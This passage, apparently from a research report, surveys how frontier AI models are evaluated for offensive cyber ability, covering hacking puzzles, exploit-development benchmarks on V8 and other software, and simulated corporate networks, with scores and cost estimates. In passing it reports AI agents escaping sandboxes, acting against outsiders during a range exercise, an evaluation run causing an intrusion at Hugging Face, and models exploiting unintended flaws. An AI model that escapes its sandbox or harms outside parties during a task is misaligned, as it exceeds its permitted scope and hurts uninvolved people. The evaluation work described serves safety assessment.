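| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% |

Small differences between rows mean little, because Irregular changed the suite between tests. It had 36 challenges in August 2025, 41 that November and 22 when Irregular tested Astra. But the rise in success from less than half to nearly all, between November 2025 and April 2026, is too large for a new selection of puzzles to explain. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. It never failed in the two domains shown, so the two it didn't solve must have been evasion tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports much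 larger gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's tests with longer scenarios and real software than on these puzzles.

### AISI's expert tasks

AISI's expert tier lasted longer as a useful test. No model could complete any of its tasks before April 2025. A year later, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave these average success rates from AISI:

| Model | Expert tasks |
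|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

The order of the top two models is uncertain. Earlier in April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported 73% for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives that model 66.7%, which would put it second. All of these percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each, or 105 attempts. If so, GPT-5.5's lead in the table is three attempts. OpenAI gives a margin of about 16 percentage points either way for GPT-5.5's pass@1, and AISI considers the model's lead on the narrow tasks to be within the margin of error. The gap of 16 points or more between these two models and the next two is stronger evidence of a difference, but margins this wide leave some doubt about that too.

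In July 2026 AISI used the narrow tasks to compare these closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. In all four tiers, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 $15.17. For these skills, a developer's restrictions on access to its best model had given defenders only a few months' lead. No open-weight model in the comparison matched GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview.

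### How fast the tasks are getting longer

A percentage score on a fixed set of tasks stops being informative once models near the top, so AISI also measures progress by task length. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method. AISI assigns each narrow task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens for each, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, was 16 minutes of expert work for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

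AISI estimates how quickly horizons double by fitting an exponential curve to those of the best model at each date. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026, looking at models since late 2024, it estimated 4.7 months. Horizons would grow almost threefold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

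Leaving out any single model changes the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other data give similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period from data collected by METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested offensive cyber tasks with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus gives a horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at a 50% success rate. AISI uses a stricter standard, so its doubling times can be compared with Lyptus's but its horizons cannot.

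AISI's longest tasks are now too short to test the limits of the newest models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. If a model never fails at the longest tasks, AISI cannot measure the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, and can give only a rough lower bound for its time horizon. The token limit is kept partly because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them at all. The published trend therefore understates what an attacker with a larger budget could get from the same model.

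### What a puzzle leaves out

Solvers know that a puzzle has a solution, so they should keep looking even if they have found nothing after an hour. A well-maintained program may have no flaw to find, and most suspicious crashes turn out to be harmless. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search real, hardened software, the model was weakest at judging which leads deserved more work and turning them into something usable. Puzzles train and test that judgement much less, because their designers want the solver to find the flaw.

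Puzzles are also narrower than real attacks. AISI points out that even expert-level ones test skills in isolation, while a real intrusion may link dozens of steps across many machines. OpenAI lists phishing, avoiding detection, adapting to an opponent, and coping with messy real-world data among the things its own puzzles don't test. Nobody is defending the target, so the model doesn't have to stay hidden and can try again after every mistake. Irregular thought that GPT-5.5 could help even highly skilled attackers find and exploit flaws. But it still saw obstacles to using these abilities in the real world, because the model was weak in areas such as operational security, which means keeping an attack hidden.

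These gaps make a high score weak evidence that a model is dangerous. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that excellent results on its puzzles and two other tests were necessary for a High rating but not sufficient. "Necessary" may be too strong, because contest authors try to make their puzzles difficult, while plenty of real intruders get in with a stolen password or through an unpatched server. A model that fails at professional puzzles could still be useful for attacking a poorly maintained network. Its low score is reassuring mainly about sophisticated attacks, and only if the testers gave it enough time and suitable tools.

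A model can be good at these puzzles without having the abilities in OpenAI's Critical definition. GPT-5.6 Sol had a nearly perfect score on the internal set, but OpenAI found that it could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. OpenAI's replacement for the old puzzles includes Sandbox Bench, which keeps the flags but uses real software of the kinds that OpenAI runs internally. All but one of the flaws in its 22 challenges were zero-days. Astra captured 10 of the 22 flags, and GPT-5.6 Sol captured one.

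## Turning known flaws into working exploits

Some tests use flaws that programmers accidentally introduced into real software and later repaired, rather than flaws planted for a hacking puzzle. The evaluator sets up the old, vulnerable version, tells the model something about the flaw and asks for an exploit. In most of these tests the model doesn't have to find the flaw, so its score mainly reflects how well it builds exploits. Most of the benchmark results in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber chapters now come from tests of this kind.

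### Two tests that models outgrew

*CVE-Bench* (2025) collected 40 vulnerabilities from CVE, a public catalogue of known flaws. All are in web applications and rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. The targets range from content management systems such as WordPress to AI applications. Each task includes a reference exploit, so evaluators know it can be solved. At first, the best agents could exploit no more than 13% of the flaws, according to *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026). By September 2026 OpenAI considered the benchmark saturated and had retired it.

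CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, but a model only has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable program. The top score in the benchmark's original paper was 20%. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, gives scores of 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from the Mythos 5.1 card because the benchmark was saturated.

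Lee and Brumley consider a crash too low a bar because a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, can cause one without any understanding of the software. They also object to using web flaws as a test. Exploiting one is usually a single step that works or fails, so a failed attempt reveals little about how close the model came.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked alike in early comparisons because both scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks used, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two harder benchmarks published in May 2026, showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

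### How ExploitBench scores partial progress

All 41 flaws in ExploitBench come from V8, the engine used by Chrome, Edge and many other programs. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the deployed version of V8, even if the flaw is already public. In the benchmark, the model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw, debugging tools and the patch that fixed it, but no example of an attack. V8's defences stay on, including its internal sandbox, which confines a web page's data to one region of memory. The test does not include the rest of the browser, which has another sandbox around the whole engine.

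Lee and Brumley divide the path to code execution into 16 capabilities on five levels. The table shows, for each of three models, the number of flaws out of 41 on which it reached each level at least once in three attempts in May 2026.

| Level | Capabilities | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the code that the patch changed | 2 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 3 | 37 | 27 | 24 |
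| Control memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Locate or control memory outside it | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Take over what the program executes | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

The first row mostly measures whether the model can read a patch. The public models' results drop most sharply at escaping V8's sandbox, which GPT-5.5 did on two flaws and Mythos Preview did on 21. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on all 18 flaws in the last row. GPT-5.5 could redirect the program on one flaw but achieved code execution there only when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's agent software.

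To calculate the overall score, the evaluator gives each flaw a percentage and takes the average. A flaw counts as 100% if the model achieved code execution. Otherwise, its percentage is the number of capabilities demonstrated, divided by 16. Suppose a model is tested on three flaws. It reaches code execution on one (100%), demonstrates 8 of the 16 capabilities on another (50%) and 4 on the last (25%). Its score is

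(100 + 50 + 25) / 3 ≈ 58%

although it produced only one working exploit. A middling score can even hide a complete failure to build exploits. The three lowest levels contain nine capabilities, so a model that achieved all nine on every flaw and then always stopped at V8's sandbox would score 56%.

A score of 100% removes this ambiguity, because a model can only get it by achieving code execution on every flaw. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

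OpenAI's score combines five attempts at each flaw, whereas Anthropic reports Mythos 5.1's results mainly per attempt. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 attempts, or 54%. It demonstrated an average of 11.80 capabilities when left alone, and 12.61 when the harness prompted it to continue after stopping early. If all the flaws were equally difficult, a 54% success rate per attempt would mean exploiting about 98% of them at least once in five attempts. The true figure for Mythos 5.1 is probably lower. Astra's score is almost twice as high as 54%, but much of the apparent gap could come from the way the two companies count.

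### Models that stop too soon

Lee and Brumley attribute most models' failure to escape V8's sandbox in their study to a limit in the models' reasoning. If the 300-turn budget had been the obstacle, most failed attempts would have used it up, but many ended with turns to spare.

A model may also leave turns unused because it stopped early on a problem it could have solved. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested this in *Stopping Is Not the Limit* with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. They allowed 2,000 turns, told the model to continue each time it stopped, and had it summarise its work and restart from the summary when its history grew too long. On the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited, MiMo's score rose from 32.4% to 53.3%.

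Models sometimes wrote in their summaries that a particular capability was impossible to achieve, and those that restarted from such a summary tended to stop again sooner. MiMo later achieved the capability in 13.7% of the cases where it had judged this impossible. Kang and colleagues then had MiMo record these judgements as unproven, and restarted it whenever it began to stop repeatedly. This raised its score to 67.0%, above the 58.6% they calculated for GPT-5.5.

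MiMo's lead over GPT-5.5 means little, since GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns. Comparing MiMo's results when it first decided to stop with its later results is more informative. A tester who accepted that first decision would have measured less than half of what the model could do. This weakens Lee and Brumley's argument from unused turns but doesn't refute their conclusion. MiMo's progress slowed as the attempts went on, and across all 41 flaws, continuing with ordinary summaries raised its average from 3.02 capabilities per attempt to only 5.39. Mythos 5.1 averaged more than twice that in 300 turns.

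Encouraging a model can also make it do worse. When Lee and Brumley had the harness send reminders during an attempt, GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures cut attempts short.

### ExploitGym and the effect of defences

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) chose breadth over detail in *ExploitGym*. Their benchmark began with 898 flaws, and the version in the latest cards has 869: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into code execution. By default, it does not see the patch, and the defences that make exploitation difficult are off. In the original study, each model had one attempt at each flaw, lasting up to two hours.

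Wang and colleagues then switched the standard defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved.

| Model | Exploits with defences off | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |

Defences thus stopped more than two-thirds of Mythos Preview's exploits and almost all of GPT-5.4's. One of GPT-5.4's successes began with a V8 flaw that crashed only a developer version and caused a harmless error in the ordinary one. The model found a variation that exposed memory in the ordinary version, then built on it step by step until it could run code. The attack failed when the defences were turned back on. A headline figure from ExploitGym therefore overstates what a model could do against a properly configured target, unless the evaluator says that the defences were on.

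By contrast, the requirement to use the intended flaw lowers the scores, because models often found an easier one nearby. Sometimes a model rejected the given flaw as useless and searched the program for another. If attacks through other flaws counted, Mythos Preview would have 226 successes and GPT-5.5 would have 210, almost closing the gap between them. The strict rule makes sense for a defender who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is, but it discards evidence relevant to judging the risk from a model, since an attacker can use any flaw that works.

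Wang and colleagues checked their AI judges against human experts on 58 cases. The judge based on GPT-5.5 was right every time, while the one based on Claude Opus 4.6 twice favoured the tested model by accepting an exploit of an unrelated flaw. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic uses the model under test as its own judge. The small check gives no sign that this would distort the results much, but a separate judge would remove the doubt.

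The realistic maximum score is below 869, because most of the flaws have no known exploit and some may be impossible to exploit. Together, all the models in the original study solved 239, including in some six-hour runs. Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours, whereas Opus 4.6 had almost stopped after 30 minutes.

Both companies report progress on the current version of ExploitGym. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 produced more exploits than Mythos 5, with time limits of two and six hours. OpenAI limits tokens instead of time and plots Astra's success rate against the number of tokens used. Astra solved more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol and needed fewer tokens, especially for the shorter solutions. Because the limits differ, the results do not show which company's model is better at developing exploits. OpenAI also kept the test environment offline as a precaution, after an earlier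 run of ExploitGym led to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

### Firefox 147 and OSS-Fuzz

Anthropic's own tests show the largest jump in performance between two models. In the test on Firefox 147, the model starts from 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 found in the browser's JavaScript engine, SpiderMonkey. The model makes five attempts per category, 250 in all, and has to work out which crashes are useful.

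| Model | Working exploits in 250 attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 181 | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 98.0% |

According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's main concern about Mythos Preview was that it could build the separate steps of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack. Anthropic reports that in 29 further attempts, the model gained partial control of the processor but did not complete an exploit.

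Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 87.2% of attempts, almost as often as Mythos 5 (90.0%), but completed far fewer exploits. The test is easier than attacking Firefox itself, because Anthropic removes the browser's process sandbox and some of its other defences. Models can also choose which crashes to exploit, so 245 successes may involve far fewer than 245 different flaws. Mythos 5.1 scored so close to the maximum that the test has almost no room left to measure a better model.

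OSS-Fuzz is harder because the model must also find the flaw. It has about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. A crash that involves a memory error scores 0.2, and greater control over memory earns more, up to 1.0 for taking over what the program executes next. Mythos 5.1 reached 1.0 on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on 4. All three found some flaw at similar rates (78.7%, 80.0% and 79.4% of attempts, respectively).

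Mythos 5.1 was therefore better than its predecessor at exploiting flaws, but no better at finding them. Its success rate also depended heavily on what it was given. It almost always produced an exploit when it started with ready-made crashes and a target with some defences missing, but it reached the top score on about 2% of targets when it started with only an entry point into patched software.

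Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), in the trade publication SecurityWeek, reported that Anthropic found the model better at discovering vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.1 had made no progress in this skill.

Anthropic rates these abilities under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy and has two cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques but still depends on people for large operations. A Tier 2 model conducts whole operations by itself and develops new offensive methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and wrote that it was getting closer to Tier 2. The company had not yet seen the model develop a new offensive capability. Its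 exploit benchmarks provide little evidence for or against that judgement because they are built mostly on old flaws.

### Searching engines and reading binaries

OpenAI uses two more public benchmarks to test tasks related to developing an exploit. It uses one of them, SEC-bench Pro, to measure how well a model discovers flaws, based on 183 known flaws in the JavaScript engines V8 and SpiderMonkey. The model must produce an input that demonstrates the flaw, and a grader runs that input on vulnerable and repaired versions of the engine. OpenAI found that the public grader could not identify the cause of a crash accurately enough, which capped the scores. For Astra, it added another AI agent that studies the attempt and checks whether repairing the suspected code makes the input harmless. Scores from before and after this change are not comparable.

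SRE-Bench covers reverse engineering. Attackers often need this skill because companies usually sell software only as compiled binaries, without the source code. Defenders use it too, for example to analyse malware, but Anthropic thinks that searching binaries for flaws is more often an offensive technique. The public Fable 5.1 therefore blocks searches for flaws in binaries but allows them in source code.

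The benchmark has 262 binaries made from 19 private programs, including network protocols and firmware, the software built into devices. To solve a binary, a model must meet six objectives. With four tries per binary, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, and Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as Sol. Because many of the binaries are variants of the same program, the test covers a narrower range of software than its size suggests. It also does not measure whether Astra could exploit what it understood.

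### Contamination and the refreshed test

A model may have been trained on the answers to a test built on disclosed flaws, or on something close to them, because the flaws, their patches and often detailed explanations are on the internet, where developers collect training data. Evaluators call this contamination. It grows with each new model, since the training data usually extends to a later date while the test stays the same. Tests built on private programs avoid this problem.

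ExploitBench changes the memory layout between runs, which blocks the crudest form of copying. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, and none received credit. But the grader cannot distinguish an approach the model invented from one it remembered. Lee and Brumley saw models use techniques from their training, much as a human expert would, and they do not claim that memorisation was absent.

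Public exploits already existed for CVE-2023-6702, a flaw in V8, but they worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that was almost perfectly reliable. Lee had privately discussed the technique it used with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about the technique, so the model is unlikely to have copied it.

According to OpenAI, Astra failed to build an exploit for the same flaw from the description and patch it had been given. It then recalled another old flaw, CVE-2024-0517, sketched an attack based on it, and achieved code execution. This could work because an old version of V8 contains flaws that researchers discovered only later. ExploitBench gave the exploit credit because it checks what an exploit can do, not which flaw it uses. ExploitGym's judge is supposed to reject such a solution.

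A model that remembers old vulnerabilities could help someone attack a company that still runs an old browser, so recall is itself a dangerous ability. But OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns zero-days, which a model can't recall because they aren't publicly known. A score that depends on recall is therefore misleading when judging whether a model meets that threshold.

OpenAI responded by building a second version of the test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. OpenAI reports that Astra achieved code execution on these flaws at a much higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits. OpenAI began reporting them to V8's maintainers. The tests used the trusted-access version of Astra.

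The new test makes it very unlikely that Astra's lead over Sol comes only from remembered flaws. The two zero-days are the strongest evidence, because they could not have appeared in training data as known vulnerabilities. But 20 flaws in a single, heavily studied program are a small sample, and a model can still remember general methods for attacking V8. OpenAI's description also emphasises the comparison with Sol, which does not measure how much of the original 100% was due to contamination. The test will need refreshing again, because a future model may have trained on material about these 20 flaws.

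Cheng and colleagues also chose flaws by date when they tested models on Anthropic's SCONE-bench, which measures attacks on smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money). They limited it to 12 exploits reported after the knowledge cutoffs of all the models tested, so no model could have seen them in training. Mythos Preview again led, exploiting every contract within eight tries and taking $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

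### From patch to exploit in hours

A patch protects those who install it, but it also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and work out how to attack those who have not updated. In June 2026 Anthropic published a study of how quickly its AI could do this. Anthropic obtained 8 working exploits from 21 Windows kernel flaws (38%) and 8 from 18 Firefox patches (44%). Although most of the flaws did not yield a working exploit, an attacker needs only one that works on the target.

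ExploitBench also gives the model the patch, so its records give some idea of how long an exploit takes and what it costs. When Mythos Preview escaped V8's sandbox, it took a little over two hours on average. On one flaw, it reached code execution in all three attempts, at a median cost of $43. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, exploited the same flaw once for $17.80. These are favourable cases, since Mythos Preview's attempts cost $204 on average and it failed to exploit most of the 41 flaws. Even that average is far below Google's $10,000 reward.

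If an organisation installs updates once a month and a skilled person needs three weeks to develop an exploit, the organisation is exposed for perhaps a week. If a model needs only an afternoon, the organisation is exposed for nearly the whole month. When exploits cost less to develop, it also becomes worthwhile to attack flaws that specialists would have ignored because too few valuable targets had them. These changes increase the risk less for browsers that update themselves than for hospital equipment or factory machines, which their owners may be unable to update for months.

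An exploit that works in the laboratory needs more work before it can be used in a real attack. Lee and Brumley point out that ExploitBench does not test whether a model can write a useful payload, evade security software or keep access to the machine afterwards. It also tests each exploit on one known version of V8, while a real attacker may not know which version the target runs. These obstacles give defenders some extra time, but only for flaws that already have a patch. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI began selling Astra, with safeguards, less than four months later.

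## Attacks on simulated networks

An exploit usually gets an intruder into one machine, but the target, such as a customer database, may be several machines further on. Evaluators use simulated networks called cyber ranges to test whether a model can complete the whole attack. AISI has experts build its ranges by arranging computers, services and vulnerabilities into a chain of steps.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a reason to test whole attacks, which is that every past incident of severe harm OpenAI studied required advanced exploits, an attack carried through from start to finish, and enough consistency to spread the damage or avoid discovery. Puzzles and exploit benchmarks mostly test the first of these, and simulated networks test the second.

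### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers on four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack has 32 steps and ends when the attacker takes over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to The Decoder, the agent starts without passwords or other credentials. It has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. The agent already has access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could break in from outside.

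The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. The range also contains ordinary IT systems that the agent has to get through.

AISI records how many steps each run completes and how many runs finish the whole attack. But the models learned only whether they had completed the task, with no signal of partial progress, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). An agent on step 15 therefore has to judge for itself whether it is making progress.

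### Results that changed within weeks

No model finished The Last Ones until April 2026. The published results then changed quickly.

| Model | Result published | Full completions in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 |

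In the April tests, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, but AISI cautioned that this was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the IT sections. In May it became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs.

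AISI attributes Mythos Preview's improvement on the same range to a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in its development. A test before release can therefore underestimate the version that people eventually use, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes.

GPT-5.5's rise from 2 to 3 successful runs could easily be chance, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of any model's true success rate. AISI may also have tested a different version, since The Decoder labels OpenAI's model in the May chart as GPT-5.5-Cyber.

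In July AISI published range results for two open-weight models. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI could not tell whether such stalls come from a lack of hacking skill or from an inability to sustain a long plan.

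Public scores for the strongest later models are harder to find. In late July, AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on one existing range and one new one. Agents acted against outsiders during this exercise, and AISI's summary concentrates on those actions and does not give completion rates. Up to late October 2026, no title on AISI's blog announced range scores for Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Astra.

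### Why full completions can appear suddenly

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model succeeds at each with probability *p*, and one failure ends the attack. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is

*p*^32

The table shows how this changes with *p*, along with the average number of steps the model completes before its first failure.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed |
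|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

A small gain in per-step reliability greatly increases the chance of completing the whole attack. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% less than doubles the average number of steps completed but almost quadruples the completion rate. The change looks even more abrupt when evaluators test only ten times. They would have about a 71% chance of seeing no completions at 90% per step, but about an 88% chance of seeing at least one at 95%. A model could therefore improve steadily from one release to the next while its reported result changes from no completions to some.

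The average number of steps completed is a better early warning than full completions, because Opus 4.6 averaged half the steps of The Last Ones before any model had finished it.

The simple calculation does not fit AISI's results very well. Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a completion rate of about 21%, but it never finished. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which would imply about 46%, but it finished 30% of its runs. Chance could explain both gaps, but so could a few steps that are much harder than the rest. A model that easily completes the first half and then almost always gets stuck at the same place can have a good average and no completions. GLM-5.2's stall after step 11 seems to fit this pattern.

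The assumption that one failure ends the attack is also wrong for these ranges, because an agent whose first idea fails can usually try another. At a 95% success rate per step, one independent retry raises the rate for each step to 99.75% and the chance of completing the attack from 19% to 92%. A model that succeeds at each step only 80% of the time would almost never complete the attack with one try per step, but would complete it in 77% of runs with three.

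In practice, retries are seldom independent. If the model lacks knowledge of a technique, it may fail at the same step 50 times, and a bad early decision can spoil several later steps. Recovery turns accidental mistakes into delays. How far the model gets in a long attack then depends less on how often it makes mistakes than on whether it detects them, keeps track of what it has tried, and has enough of its budget left to go back.

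### What a larger token budget buys

AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run on its ranges, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. A model that rereads 100,000 tokens of history before every command would reach this limit after about 1,000 commands.

The results depend heavily on the token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten separate runs of 10 million tokens would have used about as many tokens as one full run and produced no completions. In a long attack, one long run can achieve more than many short ones because each new run restarts at step 1.

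In April, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with more. Its 3 completions in 10 attempts therefore reflect performance under that limit, which an attacker could choose to exceed.

AISI also found that models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of its narrow tasks, the puzzles described earlier. The best models had a time horizon of roughly 2 hours at the usual limit of 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours at 50 million, although the second figure is partly an extrapolation because no task in the suite is that long. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

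AISI measured how token use grows with task length by comparing the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt at each task with the time a skilled person would need. It used 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Tokens grew roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so doubling the length of a task multiplied the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend, but it means that a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which most resemble a real intrusion.

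Newer models make better use of a large budget, so testing with a small budget can understate the difference between two generations. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish performance as a curve over a wide range of budgets. The curve indicates what different attackers could achieve, from those with little money to those who are well funded.

The runs are cheap by the standards of professional hacking. According to AISI, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the two Claude models, this is a little over $4 for each of the 20 hours an expert would need for the attack. None of the four models finished it, so these prices are for partial progress. Still, at these prices an attacker with a capable enough model can afford many failed runs.

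### OpenAI's range and Irregular's scenarios

OpenAI built its own cyber range with 13 shorter scenarios. In each, the model gets an abstract goal and has to plan and carry out an attack that combines the kinds of flaws and misconfigurations found in real networks. In one scenario, which includes some distractions, the model has to break into a coffee company's web application and then into the system that manages accounts across the network.

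A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. GPT-5.5 passed 12 of the 13 scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 10 and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 9. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI deploys with low reasoning effort, passed 10 when OpenAI tested it at very high effort. No model passed the scenario that required forging a trusted certificate and redirecting network traffic.

Like pass@12 on the puzzles, this is a much more lenient measure than AISI's. A model that succeeds in only 5% of trials has a 56% chance of passing. GPT-5.5's 92% on OpenAI's range is therefore compatible with its completing The Last Ones in only 2 or 3 of 10 attempts. The pass marks also don't show how close each result was. GPT-5.5 Instant failed a basic scenario about communicating with a compromised machine but passed an expanded version of it, which suggests that luck or a quirk of the set-up decided at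 least one of the results.

OpenAI does not list the range among the tests in the Astra card. To assess long attacks, it uses Irregular's CyScenarioBench, ten scenarios that test whether the model can plan an operation, adapt it and recover from failures.

| Model | Average success rate | Scenarios solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 9 of 10 |

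Astra solved nine scenarios at least once, compared with six for Sol, and was more reliable on those it solved. If Irregular ran each scenario equally often, Astra succeeded in about 66% of attempts at its nine scenarios, and Sol in about 45% of attempts at its six. Astra's nine included one that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

These scores are relevant to the part of OpenAI's Critical definition about complete attacks. They show that Astra carries out long operations much more often than its predecessor, but not that it can do so against a hardened network. OpenAI has stronger evidence for the other part, which is about zero-day exploits.

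### Networks without defenders

The main objection to range results is that nobody is defending the network. AISI's ranges lack security staff and defensive software, and agents are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. OpenAI adds that its own range has fewer irrelevant files and forgotten machines than a network that people have used for years, which makes it easier for a model to find the best route.

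An agent on an undefended range can retry after a mistake, using only more tokens, but in a monitored network a mistake may end the attack. Suppose each of the 32 steps carries a 5% risk that defenders notice the intruder and remove it. A model that never made a technical error would then finish only 19% of the time, and every retry would give the defenders another chance to detect it. Trying things until one works, the habit that helps models most on a range, could expose them in a real network.

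AISI accepted the objection and limited its conclusion. It found that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended corporate systems by itself once it had been given network access. It drew no conclusion about whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI also argued that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the best models, and planned new ones with active monitoring, security software on each machine and real-time incident response.

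AISI's narrower conclusion is still worrying, because many organisations are poorly defended, and a criminal who wants a ransom often doesn't care which of them pays. Mythos Preview took over the range in three of its first ten runs. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten such organisations' networks would have a 97% chance of at least one success, assuming that the attempts were independent and that each network was no harder than the range. The range results are much weaker evidence of whether a state could get into one particular, closely watched network.

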